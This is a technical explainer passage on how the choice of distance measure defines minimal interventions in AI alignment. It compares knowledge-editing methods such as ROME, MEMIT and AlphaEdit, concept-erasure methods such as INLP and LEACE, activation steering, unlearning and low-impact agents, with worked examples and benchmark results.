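# How the choice of distance defines a minimal intervention in AI alignment

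## What "change as little as possible" leaves to be chosen

In AI alignment, a minimal intervention is a change to a trained model, or to an agent's behaviour, that achieves a stated goal and disturbs everything else as little as possible. The goal might be to correct one fact, remove one concept, or move a box across a room. Researchers measure disturbance in several ways, and the measure they choose determines which change counts as the smallest. It therefore also determines the side effects, which are any changes the goal did not call for.

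A language model's weights are the numbers set by training. Its activations are the vectors its layers compute from a particular text. Its output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Several techniques are meant to make only small changes to one of these three.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of editing a single weight matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Concept erasure changes activations so that a class of predictors can no longer predict a concept, such as gender, from them. The method in *LEACE* (2023) does this for all linear classifiers at once.

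Activation steering adds a vector, called the steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. This can strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as refusal. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for a vector that produces a high reward while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning as removing the influence of a precisely specified part of the training data, the forget set, while keeping the influence of the rest, the retain set. The ideal result is the retrained model, the one that the same training would have produced without the forget set.

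Low-impact agents, which need not be language models, learn from reward and also receive a penalty for disrupting their surroundings. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that should carry a box across a room without breaking vases, although nobody has told it about vases.

Side effects are common enough that the choice of distance deserves some care. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. The side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering behaviour A could amplify behaviour B while steering B suppressed A.

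### The common form

With a little forcing, all five techniques fit one template:

> minimise the distance between the new thing and a baseline, averaged over some population, subject to a goal.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats editing and unlearning as a single problem of roughly this kind. On test inputs where the model's predictions should change, the new predictions must come within one tolerance of a target distribution. On test inputs where they should not change, they must stay within a second tolerance of the old predictions. The target for an edit is the corrected fact, while the target for unlearning is neutral and favours no particular answer. The distance can be KL divergence, cross-entropy or Euclidean distance between the logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities). Anyone using this template still has to make five choices.

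Two methods with the same purpose can measure change in different objects. Meng and colleagues choose the weight change that least disturbs what a layer returns for its existing contents. When working out what to write into the layer, they also penalise drift in the model's predictions for prompts such as "Space Needle is a". Their editor therefore uses two distances, one on the layer's outputs and one on the model's predictions. A more recent editor, *KLOD* (2026), limits drift in the next-token distribution itself.

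The **baseline** is usually the model before the intervention, but for unlearning it is the model retrained without the deleted data. That retrained model might well answer some questions about the deleted data partly correctly, so a model that refuses all such questions can be far from the baseline, even though it may look clean. By the standard of Yoon and colleagues, the neutral target in *KnowledgeSmith* defines a different task. Unlearning also doesn't fit neatly into the template of minimal change, because closeness to the baseline is itself the goal. For agents, the baseline is usually a world rather than a model, such as the world in which nobody ever switched the agent on.

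*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) points out that any action rearranges particles across the whole future, so no change is physically small. It proposes several alternative measures of distance. One tracks a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Another measures how much evidence an observer would need to work out whether the AI had been running.

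**The population.** An average change has to be taken over some set of texts, prompts, or states of an environment, and the choice of set can matter a great deal. Many editors protect existing knowledge by estimating, from a sample of text, which directions in a layer's inputs the model relies on. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, changed only the sample. After 20,000 edits with the editor AlphaEdit, the model Qwen3-8B scored 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the sample came from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when the model had generated the sample itself. Their explanation is that encyclopedic prose barely uses the directions that mathematics needs, so the editor treated them as free to change.

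**How strictly the goal must be met.** Meng and colleagues require the edited layer to return the new value exactly. Other methods weigh the goal against the size of the change. Armstrong and Levinstein give their agent the utility U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R measures impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts against reward. They also want u to be bounded, so that no gain on the task can outweigh an enormous impact. A designer could instead make the limit on change strict, but this can rule out the task altogether. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state can never break an egg to make an omelette, however large the reward.

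The table fills in the template with one method for each technique.

| Technique | Object compared | Baseline | Distance | Population | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing (Meng and colleagues) | Outputs of one weight matrix | The unedited matrix | Squared error | Layer inputs from Wikipedia text | Exact |
| Concept erasure (*LEACE*) | Activations | The original activations | Squared length under a weighting matrix | The data behind the activations | Exact |
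| Activation steering (Entesari and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities | The unsteered model | Quadratic approximation to KL divergence | Text from the unsteered model | Traded against the change |
| Unlearning (Yoon and colleagues) | Trained models, or their behaviour | The retrained model | Any, if stated | Prompts, where behaviour is compared | Within a tolerance |
| Low-impact agents (Krakovna and colleagues) | What the agent can still reach | The result of doing nothing | Average loss of reachability | All states, equally | Traded against the change |

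### The basic distances

We can write a change as a list of numbers d = (d₁, d₂, ...), where each entry is the amount by which one weight or activation moves. Its Euclidean length, the everyday notion of distance, is the square root of d₁² + d₂² + .... This measure weights all directions equally.

A model's predictions are more sensitive to steering in some directions than in others. Entesari and colleagues note that steering vectors of equal length can change token probabilities by very different amounts. At the extreme, a steering vector that raises every logit equally does not change the output, however long the vector is, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

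A weighting matrix M can penalize some directions more than others. The penalty on d becomes d'Md, where the prime turns the column d into a row so the product is a single number. If M is the identity matrix, this is the squared Euclidean length. If M = diag(1, 100), which has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the penalty for a step along the second axis is a hundred times that for an equal step along the first.

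Such numbers can come from covariance, which records how much a set of vectors varies in each direction and which entries vary together. Knowledge editors mostly use a similar matrix, computed without subtracting the average. They collect the input vectors, or keys, that a layer receives on ordinary text, and add up the products kk' into a matrix C. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) interprets x'Cx as the sum of the squared projections of x on the stored keys. A change therefore counts as larger along directions that existing memories use heavily than along directions they rarely use. If a layer had one key of length 1 along the first axis and a hundred such keys along the second, C would be diag(1, 100).

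The phrase "weighted by covariance" does not, on its own, specify which directions a method protects. *LEACE* also discusses the Mahalanobis norm, which weights by the *inverse* of the covariance, so changes along high-variance directions count for less. Both weightings make sense because they apply to different kinds of change. A change to the model's weights has an effect whenever an input points along it, so editing along a high-variance direction is risky. A change to an activation looks unusual only if it is large compared with the ordinary spread, so a change of a given size stands out less along a high-variance direction.

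KL divergence compares probability distributions rather than vectors. For distributions P and Q it is

> KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

the average log ratio between the two, taken under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. But it is not symmetric, and the order of the arguments can matter a good deal.

Suppose an intervention cuts a token's probability from 1% to 0.01%, and the other tokens share out the difference in proportion. From old to new, the divergence is

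> 0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats.

From new to old, it is

> 0.0001 ln(0.0001/0.01) + 0.9999 ln(0.9999/0.99) ≈ 0.009 nats.

The new-to-old figure is about a quarter of the old-to-new figure for the same change. If the token vanished altogether, the old-to-new figure would be infinite, while the new-to-old figure would barely move, to 0.010. Averaging under the old model heavily penalizes removing something the model used to produce, while averaging under the new model heavily penalizes adding something the model hardly ever produced. If the token's probability rose from 0.01% to 1% instead, the first two figures would swap. A designer who mainly fears lost abilities therefore has reason to prefer the old-to-new direction, and one who mainly fears strange new outputs has reason to prefer new-to-old.

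Published methods use different directions. The drift penalty of Meng and colleagues and the steering penalty of Entesari and colleagues both run from new to old. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also studies steering, measures unwanted change from old to new. An experiment in a related area suggests that the direction matters in practice. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained language models to match the predictions of a teacher, a copy of the same model that could see the correct answer. Switching the average from the teacher to the student lowered accuracy both on questions about recent news and on a tool-use task. The result does not carry over directly, because their divergence pulls a model towards a teacher, whereas a minimal intervention holds a model near its baseline.

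The two directions of KL divergence nearly agree when the change is small. If the token's probability drops only from 1% to 0.9%, they give 0.000054 and 0.000052 nats. For changes this small, KL divergence is approximately half the weighted squared length d'Md, where the matrix M is the Fisher metric.

### The smallest change that meets one goal

With a weighting matrix in hand, the simplest version of the problem has an exact answer. Let the goal be a single linear requirement, q'd = b. In steering, q would be the direction along which the score for some concept climbs fastest, and b the amount by which the score should rise. The task is to minimise d'Md/2 subject to q'd = b. (The half only tidies the algebra.)

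Assume that every direction costs something, so that M has an inverse. Attach a Lagrange multiplier ν to the requirement and set the derivative with respect to d to zero. This gives Md = νq, so d = νM⁻¹q. Putting that back into q'd = b fixes ν, and the result is

> d = b M⁻¹q / (q'M⁻¹q).

No change smaller than d meets the goal. Any other change that meets it has the form d + e with q'e = 0, and half its squared length under M is d'Md/2 + e'Md + e'Me/2. The middle term equals νe'q, which is zero, and the last term is positive unless e is zero.

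The solution uses the inverse of the matrix M, so it favours directions in which M gives changes little weight. Wang and colleagues derive the same formula for steering, where M is the pullback Fisher metric (the Fisher metric carried back from the output to an earlier layer). They observe that the usual practice of adding a fixed vector amounts to setting M to the identity.

If q = (1, 1) and b = 1, the two entries of d must add up to 1. When M is the identity, d is (0.5, 0.5). When M = diag(1, 100), M⁻¹q is (1, 0.01) and q'M⁻¹q is 1.01, so d is about (0.99, 0.01), with nearly all the movement in the entry that M weights less.

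Under the weighted distance, the even split scores (0.25 + 25)/2, or about 12.6, roughly 25 times the lopsided change's 0.495. Under the Euclidean distance the ranking reverses, with 0.25 for the even split and 0.49 for the lopsided change. Both changes meet the goal exactly, and each is minimal under its own distance, so the algebra doesn't favour either one. Preferring the lopsided change requires a reason to think the second axis really is a hundred times more sensitive.

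The two distances can give the same intervention. If q were (1, 0), both would give (1, 0), and in general they give the same direction whenever M⁻¹q points along q. Multiplying M by a constant doesn't change the result, because only the relative weights matter.

Relative prices are no longer enough once the goal is soft. Suppose the designer minimises (q'd − b)²/2 + λd'Md/2, so that missing the goal is allowed at a price. The best change keeps the same direction but shrinks to

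> d = b M⁻¹q / (λ + q'M⁻¹q).

With λ = 1 in the example, the Euclidean method delivers 67% of the requested change and the weighted method only 50%. Comparing two penalties at the same λ could therefore make one method look gentler just because it delivers less of the requested change.

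## Measuring change in the weights: knowledge editing

Retraining a large model to correct one fact is far too expensive, and ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact tends to disturb others. Knowledge-editing methods are based on the idea that a model stores each fact in an identifiable place. If so, a formula can give a small change to one matrix that rewrites the fact and barely affects the matrix's output for other inputs.

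Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They gave the model 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the clean activations one at a time. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came through the feed-forward layers, and little through attention, which moves information between tokens. Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes one matrix in one middle feed-forward layer.

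### One fact, one key

ROME treats this matrix, W, as a lookup table. The input is a key k that represents the subject, and the output Wk is a value that holds what the model has stored about it. To find the key for the Space Needle, ROME averages the layer's input over 50 short random passages that end in the name. To find the new value, it uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". The gap r is the new value minus the old one. The edit adds a matrix Δ to W, and the goal is Δk = r.

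Infinitely many matrices meet this goal. ROME uses the one that changes the layer's outputs least for typical keys x. A row d of Δ shifts one entry of the output by d'x, and the average square of that shift is d'Cd, where C is the average of xx' over typical keys. Each row therefore has to close its own entry of the gap at the lowest possible d'Cd. This is the single-goal problem from the previous section, with C as the weighting matrix. Stacking the rows gives

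> Δ = r k'C⁻¹ / (k'C⁻¹k).

The formula weights only the input side of the matrix, and Kwon and colleagues prove that an extra weighting on the output side would cancel out.

A small example shows what the weighting does. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, a key k = (1, 0), a gap r = 1, and

> C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The 0.8 means that the two entries of a typical key mostly rise and fall together. The shortest change that meets the goal is (1, 0), with squared length 1 and disturbance d'Cd = 1. ROME's change, (1, −0.8), is larger, with squared length 1.64, but it reduces the disturbance by almost two-thirds, to 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36.

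For a typical key such as (1, 1), the extra entry cancels most of the change, so ROME's edit moves the output by only 0.2, compared with 1 for the shortest edit. For a key that is rare under this C, such as (1, −1), ROME's edit moves the output by 1.8, while the shortest edit still moves it by 1. ROME reduces the change for common keys partly by increasing it for rare ones, which helps to explain why performance on mathematics dropped so much when Kwon and colleagues took the keys from Wikipedia.

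Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts to write into a model. Later studies of editing mostly use the same three scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- Generalization is the same share on rephrased questions.
- Specificity comes from questions about similar subjects, whose answers should stay as they are. It is the share on which the true answer still beats the newly written one.

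Each score compares two probabilities, so a model reduced to noise should get about 50%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the edits survived.

For single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 100% efficacy and 96.4% generalization, while specificity fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Plain fine-tuning also reached 100% efficacy, but specificity fell to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues also tested fine-tuning with a cap on how far any one weight could move, which is fairly close to a test of raw weight distance. The cap kept specificity at 70.3%, but generalization was only 48.7%. This suggests that small movements in the weights are a poor guide to a good edit, although ROME also has its own way of choosing what to write, which may explain some of the difference. Specificity also doesn't measure whether an edit changes the other facts that ought to follow from it.

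### A softer goal or a harder guarantee

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands together. It no longer requires each key to return exactly its new value. Instead it minimises a sum of squared errors, some on the old keys and some on the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two editors as versions of one objective, with an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares term in MEMIT. The solution is

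> Δ = R K'(λC + KK')⁻¹,

where the columns of K are the new keys, the columns of R are the gaps, and λ sets how much the old keys count. With a single key this becomes r k'C⁻¹ / (λ + k'C⁻¹k), which is the soft-goal formula from the previous section. In the two-input example with λ = 1, the edit is about (0.74, −0.59). It has the same direction as ROME's edit and goes 74% of the way to the new value.

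MEMIT also spreads its weight changes over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the open model GPT-J. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in one pass, GPT-J scored 98.9% on efficacy and 73.7% on specificity, down from 83.5% before editing. When ROME was applied to one fact after another, its performance began to degrade at 32 edits and ended at about 50% on all three scores. With only a few edits, though, ROME generalized better than MEMIT, and the paper attributes this to ROME's exact constraint.

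Unlike MEMIT, which relaxes the goal, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes the protection strict. It estimates C from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and splits it into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the sampled keys use that direction. AlphaEdit changes the weights only in directions with eigenvalues of 0.01 or less. If those eigenvalues were exactly zero, no edit could alter the layer's output for any of the sampled keys. In terms of weighting matrices, AlphaEdit gives infinite weight to changes in the excluded directions. In the permitted directions, it penalizes the ordinary squared length of the change and any disturbance to the keys of earlier edits.

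In the two-input example, C has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so no direction is free and AlphaEdit couldn't write the fact. If the two entries of every typical key were equal, C would be [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and the direction (1, −1) would be free. The edit (1, −1) would then meet the goal without any disturbance, and its squared length would be 2, though AlphaEdit's penalty on length would shrink it somewhat. Here too, reducing the disturbance to zero makes the weight change longer.

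Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On six tests of general language ability, the model edited with AlphaEdit stayed at its original level even after 3,000 edits, while scores for the other methods had fallen towards zero by 2,000.

AlphaEdit's specificity fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after, a large loss for a method with a proof that it leaves preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and it holds only approximately for those, because AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. A question about another subject has its own key, and part of that key can lie in the directions that AlphaEdit allows edits to change.

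### Thousands of edits

In realistic use, corrections arrive in a stream rather than all at once, and the way they arrive seems to matter as much as how many there are. MEMIT's 10,000 edits in one pass left GPT-J with 73.7% specificity, whereas Fang and colleagues measured 63.6% after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote all 20,877 facts of a CounterFact stream into GPT-J one at a time. MEMIT finished with 49.5% efficacy and 50.5% specificity, both close to the 50% expected from chance.

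Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, also edited GPT-J one fact at a time. Specificity started to decline early and fell continuously with both ROME and MEMIT. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits, but not indefinitely. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its efficacy, generalization and specificity at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, efficacy had dropped to between 48% and 49% in all four models they followed. By 10,000, it had recovered to 69% in Llama-3-8B and 98% in GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artifact of the measurement.

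The edits also damaged abilities that have little to do with the edited facts. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. XSTest checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and still answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. The model's score on it held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, although none of the edits targeted this safety behaviour.

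Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited models were already writing incoherent text at 2,000 edits, even though the probability scores matched the published ones. The incoherence remained after they fixed a fault in the text-generation code, but they couldn't rule out another fault in the software.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer architectures, with efficacy of 49% on Phi-3 and 45% on Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, a normalization step rescales the feed-forward output before the rest of the model receives it. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks AlphaEdit's assumption that the effect of a weight change is simply added to the input of later layers. If so, AlphaEdit measured the disturbance from its edits before the rescaling, when it should have measured it afterward.

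### Why small steps don't stay small

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* that single updates were tiny compared with the matrix W. But over a sequence of edits, the largest singular value of W, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input, kept rising, while the smallest hardly changed. They give the extreme case of making the same edit N times, which changes W by N times as much as one edit.

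The squared size of a sum of edits is the sum of their squared sizes plus twice the overlap between every pair. Suppose each of 10,000 edits has size 0.01. The total has size 1 if their directions are unrelated, because the overlaps are then zero, and size 100 if they all point the same way. This holds for both Euclidean length and length weighted by C, so a better weighting matrix doesn't remove the problem.

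The choice of baseline makes the problem worse. When ROME is applied repeatedly, it measures each disturbance from the weights left by the previous edit, so damage from earlier edits isn't counted when measuring the next one. Each edit can therefore be minimal even if the edits together move the weights far from those of the original model.

So far this allows growth in proportion to the number of edits, at worst. Liu and colleagues found something faster. In Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) grew roughly exponentially under MEMIT, and editing quality fell as it grew. Their explanation begins with an exact identity. For the plain case where C is the identity matrix, one edit changes the squared norm by

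> ‖W_new‖² − ‖W_old‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²,

where v_old is the value that the key returned before the edit and v_new is the value that the editor writes. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

New values tend to be longer than old ones, and the difference widens as the matrix grows. The editor finds v_new by starting from v_old and adding a correction. A larger matrix returns a larger v_old, so the search starts and ends at a longer vector. Writing that vector into the matrix enlarges the matrix again. Liu and colleagues fitted the squared lengths of both values as linear functions of ‖W‖², and the slope was steeper for new values. Under these fits, each edit multiplies the matrix's expected squared norm by a roughly constant factor above 1. If that factor were 1.001, the squared norm would be 2.7 times its original value after 1,000 edits and 148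 times after 5,000.

Capping each correction at a fixed length doesn't stop this, because the editor still adds the correction to a starting value that keeps growing.

The growth occurs even without covariance weighting, which made ROME's edit in the two-input example longer than necessary. The derivation uses the identity matrix instead, so every edit is already the shortest possible.

The growth also weakens AlphaEdit's guarantee. The free directions can have eigenvalues of up to 0.01, so the disturbance to the sampled keys can reach 0.01 times the squared length of the total change. This is negligible for a short change, but not for one whose squared length is in the thousands. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, the protection would hold for any number of edits, because a sum of edits within the free directions also stays within them.

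### Anchoring the sum

Ma and colleagues proposed PRUNE, an editor that shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated update. When Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B, making edits one at a time, PRUNE collapsed after about 400 edits, no later than MEMIT did.

Liu and colleagues instead control the length of the values. They make some pilot edits to the unedited model and record the typical length of a new value. They then rescale every new value to that length, keeping its direction, before writing it. By the identity above, once the matrix has grown enough to return values longer than this reference, an edit reduces its norm, so the norm stays bounded.

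With this norm anchoring, MEMIT collapsed on Llama-3-8B after 1,500 edits instead of 400. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed after 4,000 edits, lasted through the whole stream of more than 21,000. Because the rescaling changed little else, this is stronger evidence than the correlation that norm growth causes collapse. Norm growth can't be the only cause, though, because MEMIT still collapsed at 1,500 edits.

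Liu and colleagues tested whether the shorter values weaken each edit by making 1,000 separate edits, each to a fresh copy of the model. Efficacy was unchanged for MEMIT and one point higher for AlphaEdit. Among the quarter of edits whose values the rescaling shortened most, MEMIT's overall score fell by 1.2 points and AlphaEdit's rose slightly.

*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLSEdit, which changes the baseline to the original weights W₀. It keeps every edit so far in one least-squares problem and adds two penalties, both measured from W₀. One is λ² times the squared length of W − W₀, and the other is μ² times the squared change in the layer's outputs for a fixed sample of keys. Together they penalize the total change, weighted by the matrix λ²I + μ²C, where C sums the products of the sampled keys. A recursive formula updates the solution,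 so a new edit takes no more computation after 10,000 earlier edits than after ten.

After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, RLSEdit had 89.9% efficacy and AlphaEdit had 66.8%. The first 500 edits still scored 71.2% at the end of the run. RLSEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit depends heavily on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two editors had nearly equal efficacy, at 94.5% and 94.1%, and AlphaEdit was slightly ahead on generalization and specificity.

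The two penalties also allow a rough comparison of the two distances. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty on raw length, efficacy on Llama-3-8B fell only to 87.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B did best without it. The penalty on outputs therefore seems to provide most of the protection. Removing that penalty is a less clean test, because it can make the equations numerically unstable.

Over a long stream of edits, the original model gradually loses influence on the weights, because each edit adds a term to the least-squares problem while the two penalties stay fixed. Wang and colleagues prove that with λ and μ fixed, and a reasonably stable mix of edits, the weights converge to the best fit to the edits alone. To maintain the original model's relative influence, a designer would have to raise λ² and μ² in proportion to the number of edits.

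The table collects the CounterFact results for Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues wrote one fact at a time, which is the harder setting.

| Editor | Source | Edits | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fang and colleagues | 0 | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| AlphaEdit | Fang and colleagues | 2,000 | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit | Suresh and Hariharan | 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| AlphaEdit | Suresh and Hariharan | 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% |
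| AlphaEdit | Wang and colleagues | 10,000 | 66.8% | 51.8% |
| RLSEdit | Wang and colleagues | 10,000 | 89.9% | 60.6% |
| AlphaEdit | Liu and colleagues | 20,877 | 66.3% | 50.0% |
| Norm anchoring | Liu and colleagues | 20,877 | 98.0% | 60.4% |

Both remedies preserve the edits much better than the neighbouring facts. Specificity is about 60%, compared with nearly 90% for the unedited model and 50% for random guessing. On Qwen2.5-7B, specificity fell less, from 86.2% before any editing to 73.2% after the full stream of edits with norm anchoring.

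## Measuring change in representations: concept erasure

Unlike knowledge editing, concept erasure changes a model's activations and not its weights. A lender might use it to keep an applicant's gender from affecting a model's loan score, and a researcher might delete grammatical information to find out how much a model relies on it.

Later layers compute only from the activations they receive, so if no predictor can read gender from the activations at some layer, the later layers can't use gender either. Working on activations therefore avoids having to work out what those layers compute. *LEACE* adds the condition that the predictors must be powerful enough compared with the model. Setting every activation to zero would also stop predictors from reading gender, so the aim is also to move the activations as little as possible on average, in the hope of preserving whatever else they encode.

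### From many projections to one

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removed the information it used. For a binary concept, a linear classifier scores a vector by its component along one direction. Deleting that component by orthogonal projection leaves the classifier unable to predict the concept. A new linear classifier can often still find the concept afterwards, so their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), repeats the two steps until no linear classifier can predict it.

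GloVe embeddings represent each word by one fixed vector. After 35 rounds of INLP on these embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

In each round of INLP, an orthogonal projection moves every vector to the nearest point that the current classifier can't use, so each round makes a minimal change. The combined change may not be minimal, as with repeated knowledge edits. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. Their alternative, RLACE, is a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and an orthogonal projection trained to prevent this. The projection can remove only a fixed number of directions, and the designer picks the smallest number that works.

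For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction given by the covariance between the vectors and the concept. For classification, RLACE relaxes the problem to a convex one and alternates gradient steps between the two players.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses a simpler method, a single projection along the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

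### What a linear predictor can read

*LEACE* explains why one projection can be enough. Activations are linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The paper proves that activations are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

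If all the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant one under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class mean. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. Equal means make the average output the same for every class, so a constant predictor that always gives this output does at least as well. Equal means are also necessary under cross-entropy, because if the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to a constant predictor lowers its loss.

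The class means are equal exactly when each entry of the activation has zero covariance with an indicator for each class. This is because the covariance equals p times the gap between the class mean and the overall mean, where p is the probability of the class. For a concept with two classes, let c be the vector of covariances between the activation's entries and the indicator for one class. An eraser that multiplies each activation by a matrix P, and perhaps adds a constant, guards the concept if and only if Pc = 0.

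The restriction to convex losses matters. Suppose a number equals 1 for nine in ten members of one group and −9 for the rest, while in the other group it equals −1 for nine in ten members and 9 for the rest. Both groups have a mean of zero, so logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess, yet the sign of the number identifies the group 90% of the time.

### The smallest linear erasure

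The condition Pc = 0 determines which direction P must remove, but it leaves open where the projected activations end up. INLP and RLACE both use orthogonal projections. LEACE instead chooses the P that minimises the mean squared change, in three steps:

1. Whiten: subtract the mean μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Every direction now has variance 1, and no two perpendicular directions correlate.
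2. Project: find the component of the result along the whitened concept direction, Σ^(−1/2)c.
3. Unwhiten: multiply that component by Σ^(1/2) to return it to the original coordinates, and subtract it from the activation.

For a two-way concept, the steps combine into

> r(x) = x − c · c'Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (c'Σ⁻¹c).

The factor c'Σ⁻¹(x − μ) is the best linear estimate, from x, of how far the concept's value is from its average. LEACE therefore moves each activation along c by an amount proportional to this estimate.

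This is ROME's formula applied to erasure. Erasure adds a matrix Δ to the identity matrix, requires Δc = −c, and minimises the average squared length of Δx. As in ROME, weighting the output side cancels out, so LEACE is optimal under every weighting matrix.

In a two-coordinate example, x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The concept correlates only with x₁, so c points along (1, 0). Orthogonal projection along c sets x₁ to 0, so the mean squared change is 1. LEACE replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. The change is x₁ − 0.8x₂, and its mean square is 0.36, by the same arithmetic as in the two-input example of ROME's edit.

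INLP with a least-squares classifier does worst here. The best linear predictor of the concept is proportional to x₁ − 0.8x₂, because subtracting part of x₂ cancels variation in x₁ that is unrelated to the concept. Projecting out the direction (1, −0.8) leaves the data on a line through (0.8, 1), and position on that line still correlates with the concept. A second round removes this remaining direction too, setting both coordinates to zero and giving a mean squared change of 2.

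LEACE's change is 0.36 for any nonzero correlation with the concept, however weak. An eraser given the true label of each example can make a smaller change, and *LEACE* derives the one that makes the smallest. This eraser shifts each class so that its mean matches the overall mean. If the concept's correlation with x₁ were 0.3, the change would be only 0.09. However, labels are seldom available when a model is running.

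### Gender in biographies and grammar in every layer

The main fairness test in *LEACE* used the language model BERT and short biographies labeled by gender and profession. LEACE was the only method to reduce linear prediction of gender to chance with a small change to the embeddings. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The paper measured bias as the gap between women and men in the true positive rate, the share of people in a profession whom the classifier assigns to it. The typical gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

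Re-fitting the classifier to the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it undid most of that improvement, and the gap went back up to 0.158. A likely reason is that the gap compares true positive rates within each profession, while guardedness holds for the dataset as a whole. As Ravfogel and colleagues noted when they introduced INLP, gender may still be readable among nurses alone even when it is guarded across the whole dataset.

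A second set of experiments removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from one BERT layer at a time to find where the model uses it. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left a linear classifier able to predict the part of speech better than chance. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so a researcher's conclusion about where the model uses this information would have depended on the erasure method.

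The paper then erased part of speech from every layer of larger language models, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. The erasers must be fitted from the first layer to the last, because each erasure changes the next layer's input. The comparison method was SAL (spectral attribute removal), which also guarantees linear guardedness but uses an orthogonal projection.

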